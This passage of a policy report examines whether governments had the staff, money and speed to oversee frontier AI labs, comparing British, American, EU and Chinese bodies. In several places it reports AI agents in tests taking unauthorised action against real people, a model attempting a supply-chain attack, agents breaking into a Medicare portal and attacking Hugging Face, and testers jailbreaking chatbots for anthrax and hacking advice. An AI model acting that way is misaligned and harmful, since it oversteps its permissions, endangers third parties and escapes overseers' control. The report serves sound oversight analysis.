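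California's rule on complaints might have helped the directors more. It requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the law, and to share those reports with their directors and officers every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer accused in it. With this rule, OpenAI's outside directors might have learned about problems with safety processes without relying on Altman.

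None of the three laws expressly requires a lab to tell an authority that it has dismissed its chief executive, and no critical safety incident is known to have occurred that week. The accusations in Sutskever's document alone would not have shown the "specific and substantial danger" to the public that California's whistleblower rules require. The table below compares the states' powers at the time with those of a hypothetical supervisor modelled on bank supervisors.

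| Authority | What it would have been told | By whom and how soon | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Risks from internal models, and any protected complaints | OpenAI every three months, and staff at any time | Sued over a broken duty |
| New York | The contents of OpenAI's disclosure statement | OpenAI, when it filed the statement | Sued over a broken duty, or written rules for next time |
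| Illinois | Whether senior safety staff had real authority | OpenAI, within 30 days of receiving the yearly audit | Sued over a broken duty |
| Bank-style supervisor | The directors' reasons and the evidence for them | Resident examiners, perhaps before the dismissal | Questioned Altman, delayed releases and assessed the new directors |

The state authorities would have learned of the dismissal from the news. Their lawsuits would have taken months or years, while OpenAI's board lasted only five days after the dismissal.

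A bank-style supervisor would have had a better chance, although it could not have forced 745 employees to stay or stopped Microsoft from offering them jobs. It could have read Sutskever's document, privately interviewed the executives who had complained, and told the staff and Microsoft whether the board had serious grounds for firing Altman. Some employees would still have preferred Altman, but they would have heard from someone who had seen the evidence and had no stake in the company.

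## Did governments have the knowledge, staff and speed to govern the labs?

A bank-style supervisor could have helped OpenAI's directors only if its examiners had understood what they were reading. Regulatory capacity is the knowledge, staff, money, access, legal authority and speed that a government needs to oversee an industry. In late 2023 the United States, Britain and the EU were short of all of these. By December 2026 Britain had a skilled testing institute, but it had no power over the labs. The EU had that power but only a small staff to use it. The US government had shown that it could act against a lab within hours, but it had done so with little help from its own experts.

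### What legislators knew

American legislators in 2023 depended on the labs to explain the technology they were supposed to regulate. A New York Times investigation, republished by Deccan Herald that December, described how Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had spent years giving talks on AI to a few congressional aides in Washington, and how lawmakers packed the talks after ChatGPT came out. Ted Lieu, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, said, "We're not experts." In May he hosted a dinner where Sam Altman met more than 50 lawmakers.

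Microsoft and Google had 169 lobbyists between them, about one for every three members of Congress, and many of them met lawmakers or White House officials about AI in the first half of 2023. Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the same period. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists, Anthropic hired two lobbying firms, and a trade group announced a $25 million campaign to promote AI's benefits. Industry groups warned Europeans that rules could put Europe behind the United States, and companies warned Americans that China might pull ahead.

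These figures are better evidence of the labs' access to officials than of their influence over them. Lobbying disclosures record meetings but don't show whether those meetings changed any votes. Nor did the labs always argue for weaker law; Altman asked the Senate to require licensing. The White House commitments of July 2023 are clearer evidence that the government depended on the labs, because officials asked the companies to write the first draft and had few experts of their own who could tell what it left out.

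Better briefings would have closed only part of the gap in knowledge between governments and the labs. A university researcher could have taught legislators how a model works, but only the labs knew what they were training and what their unreleased models could do. Nobody knew what the next generation could do, not even the people who built the systems, according to Matt Clifford, Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI. A government that wanted to know what a model could do had to run its own tests.

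Britain has since built a source of advice outside the companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister. In June 2026, by contrast, the US administration stopped its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from publishing assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still appeared on the British institute's website in July. But members of Congress who wanted an independent view of the newest American models had to rely on Britain or private researchers.

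### Staff and money

All three governments founded expert bodies in late 2023 or soon after. The table compares their resources with those of the labs.

| Body | Around the end of 2023 | Staff in 2026 | Money | Pay and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024 | More than 100 technical staff | £240 million from the June 2025 Spending Review | Up to £145,000 a year, except for senior leaders |
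| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Announced in November 2023, with $10 million for fiscal 2024 | Less than a third of the British number | $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Officials hope to attract experts for "tours of duty" |
| EU AI Office | Not yet founded | More than 140, including 71 in the two units closest to the labs | Part of the Commission's budget | Contract posts in both units |
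| Frontier labs | About 770 employees at OpenAI | Thousands at OpenAI | $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchases and leases due within a year | Some packages worth millions of dollars |

Britain hired fastest. Its AI Security Institute had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. By March 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the department that runs it. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a £240 million award, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's total backing at £360 million, or about $480 million.

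The American centre has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Its $10 million for 2026 was part of the $55 million that Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for AI research, according to a congressional letter on the website of ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times.

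Congress and the administration both say they want to spend more on the centre. According to figures from NIST (2026), the president's 2027 budget would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million but cut NIST's overall funding by more than a quarter, excluding projects specified by Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, also sponsored a separate bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. He thinks it will need about $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), but he withdrew an amendment that would have provided that amount.

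All these sums are far smaller than the labs' spending. Heim and Koessler calculated a price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations. At that price, a training run the size of GPT-4's would have cost about $15 million, more than the American body's budget for its first year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes.

A testing body does not need to match this, because it examines models instead of training them. In Britain's hardest hacking test, a typical attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in computing. People who can design such a test and understand the result are scarce, and governments have to hire them away from companies that can pay far more. The Star reports that many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Ian Hogarth, who helped to found the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining,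 to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. Few people would accept a job that forced them to sell such shares, even though the rule is easy to defend.

The EU's AI Office has a harder job than either testing body because it must also enforce a law. It has sole authority over the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so no national regulator can make up for a shortage of staff there (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that just over 40 people worked in the office's safety unit. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission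 expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that Axel Voss, the German MEP, had called for at least 200 in those units. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Nobody has enforced such a law before, so these targets are informed guesses. A new panel of 60 independent scientists will help, but as outside advisers they cannot replace full-time investigators.

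### What a public testing body can do

The British institute's work in 2026 is the best evidence of what a government can learn with about 100 specialists. In one project, its staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. They also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice from it. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the flaws. The institute has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested.

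AISI's hacking tests use simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company with separate account systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. A model started with a connection to the network but no account. It had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would let it take control of the research computers. The designers had not planted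 any route for it to find.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

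The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in a router's settings gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test did measure a real improvement. The best models now always pass, so the test can no longer be used to compare them.

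The institute's forecasts have gone out of date just as quickly. It estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) and the second about 5.9 times (2^(12/4.7)), so a rule based on the November estimate would have been badly out of date by the following autumn.

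Government testers can also cause accidents, so they have to meet any containment standard that governments set for labs. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The institute published its findings and tightened its security.

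The British institute still depends on the labs' cooperation. It does not learn how they train their leading models, and it normally needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards. It has much more freedom with open models, but it found that the best of these were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without the labs' consent, its knowledge of the most advanced hacking abilities would therefore be roughly half a year out of date.

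Foreign governments could also cut off the institute's access to models. The institute examined Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate. The American export controls of June 2026 then barred foreign governments from using both models. A Commons committee warned the following month that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). No British law could fully solve this, because most of the labs are American.

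### The pacing problem and the European calendar

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Governments have trouble keeping up even when writing voluntary rules. In May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's head of digital policy, promised a code of conduct with the United States "within weeks", but the G7 published its version only at the end of October.

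The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, is a deeper difficulty. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because it would still be acting before anyone knew enough about the harm.

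The EU's AI Act suffered from both. EU officials brought together 52 experts in Brussels in mid-2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. The Commission worked from their advice, and a committee of the European Parliament held nearly 50 hearings and meetings. In 2020 policymakers decided to regulate uses of AI and largely leave the underlying models alone, and Vestager called the resulting draft "future-proof".

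Ignorance only partly explains that choice. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft, objecting that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Dragoș Tudorache had argued before ChatGPT's release that the Act must cover general-purpose models. The release then led many more people to take these warnings seriously.

| Date | The AI Act | AI models |
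|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| November 2022 | Governments and Parliament are still working on their positions | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Parliament is still debating the draft | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | Google announces Gemini |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI releases o1 a month later |
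| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra a month later |
| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | GPT-4 will be more than four years old |

The wait from proposal to enforcement was about 63 months. Negotiators reached an agreement after 32 months, so about half the wait came afterward. Formal adoption and publication took about eight months, companies then had a year before their duties began, and the AI Office had to wait one more year for its powers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that developers of older models generally got two extra years to comply.

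So democratic debate accounts for only half of the delay. The other half came from a timetable that legislators wrote into the Act, and they could have chosen a shorter one. Because of that timetable, the AI Office could not yet require labs to hand over documents when OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July.

### How China moved faster

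China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version took effect on 15 August. Europeans waited about 44 months after ChatGPT's release for enforceable rules on general-purpose models.

The Chinese government could move quickly because seven agencies could issue the rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, without a vote in the legislature. The regulator had also recently written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and sound, so it already had a registration system and officials who knew how to run it. It called the new measures "interim", which made them easier to revise. It also weakened its April draft, which would have made companies responsible for ensuring that generated content was true. The final version asked them to take steps to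 make it more accurate.

This speed came with serious limits on free expression, because officials checked, among other things, whether a chatbot's answers were politically acceptable before clearing it. Developers also had to use lawful training data that did not infringe intellectual property. S&P Global expected Chinese systems to learn from different data than Western ones. If the regulator refused a service for bad reasons, an independent court, an opposition party or a newspaper could do little about it.

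The rules were also narrow. They covered services for the public in China and exempted models that a company developed but did not offer to the public there, so a Chinese lab would not have broken the rules if its agents had escaped from an internal test. China showed that a state can quickly control what chatbots say, but its 2023 rules left out most of what overseeing a frontier lab requires.

The United States has acted even faster under existing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after Anthropic launched it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*. It used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. A speaker in the Lords debate said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to respond. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the company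 disabled the models for everyone because it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the decision. Normal rule-making would have required the government to give reasons and allow the company time to answer them.

### Can law keep up?

Legislators can set a law's aims and leave the details to an agency. The AI Act does this by letting the European Commission change the compute threshold, and the Commission lists help with such delegated acts among the AI Office's tasks. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes an American bill that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to define dangerous capabilities. Developers of covered models would have seven days to report signs that a model had tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown.

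Delegating to an agency saves time only if the agency can do the work. The same department had not finished the reporting rule for President Biden's order after 15 months. Much of the work under the bill would probably fall to the underfunded American centre.

Adjustable thresholds have a similar limitation. Officials can easily change a compute threshold, but compute is a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is closer to what legislators care about, but somebody has to keep building tests for it. If a law had defined a dangerous model as one that could defeat Zero Energy, it would have covered none of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.6 Sol. It would then have covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every attempt. The law would have correctly identified Astra as dangerous but given the government no time to prepare.

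Codes of practice are quicker to revise than statutes. Experts finished the EU's code for general-purpose models within a year of the AI Act entering into force, whereas the Act had taken more than two and a half years to negotiate. But the AI Office draws up codes in cooperation with the leading developers, so it again depends on company expertise, as legislators did in 2023. A company may also refuse to sign, as Meta did.

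All these methods leave the law flexible, and flexible law needs more staff. Schuett and colleagues prefer to start with broad principles, but acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules. They want governments to build up regulatory capacity "urgently".

An expiry date would force legislators to review a law after, say, three years. This suits a technology that may have changed completely by then, and it makes cautious legislators more willing to support a law that might turn out badly. But expiry dates are risky in the United States, where Congress has not passed even one general law on frontier AI and would have to keep renewing it. Companies that disliked a law could obstruct its renewal.

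Special hiring rules have the best record of these remedies. Britain offered high pay by civil service standards, let specialists come for a few years and put people from the labs in senior posts. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted similar "tours of duty" at the American centre. Short stays keep skills current, but staff who expect to return to a lab may hesitate to antagonise it. Barring them from working for companies they had recently examined would reduce that risk but make recruitment harder.

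### The case for slow legislation

Slowness can also prevent bad law, as it did with the AI Act. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within 18 months, it would have finished just before ChatGPT appeared, and the law would have largely ignored the models behind ChatGPT. The long negotiation gave legislators time to cover those models. Tudorache said at the time that they did not want to do too little or to "overregulate things that are not yet clear".

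A licensing law in the United States might also have gone wrong in 2023, because there was no reliable test. Mistakes in a law are hard to undo once it has created an agency and an industry has paid to comply.

This argument, like Britain's case for building expertise first, is much weaker against duties to report accidents or let officials examine a model. Waiting also helps only if someone uses the time to learn. The EU changed its draft in response to ChatGPT, while the US Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models by the end of 2026.

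### Was the obstacle capacity or political will?

A lack of expertise does not seem to have been the main obstacle to firm rules. Britain has the best experts of any government, but it has not introduced the law that Labour promised. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the AI Security Institute has world-class skills but little connection to regulatory action. Hiring more testers would not strengthen that connection.

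The American government was willing to use a drastic power, export controls, without waiting for its experts. Transformer reports that the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls, but that its findings had little effect on the decision, which several advisers and business leaders with access to Trump competed to influence.

Political choices have also kept those experts weak. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading the centre. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by November officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated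 Press that its findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. That is possible, but the centre had already lost the right to publish.

The EU best supports the view that capacity was the real constraint. Its legislators passed a binding law against the wishes of three large governments, and the AI Office began using its powers within weeks of getting them. But 71 people must now supervise every general-purpose model sold in Europe, including models from companies that can each assign more lawyers to a case than the office has investigators. Even there, politicians decide how many posts the office has.

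Capacity mattered more than political will in 2023, because governments could not have judged a model's safety even if they had wanted to. Capacity also affects will, since a legislator who cannot assess a company's warning about lost jobs or Chinese competition will find it hard to vote against the company. Accidents can change minds faster than expertise does. The day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte told a House hearing that this showed how urgent the American centre's work was. In November the centre still had $10 million a year and no permanent head.
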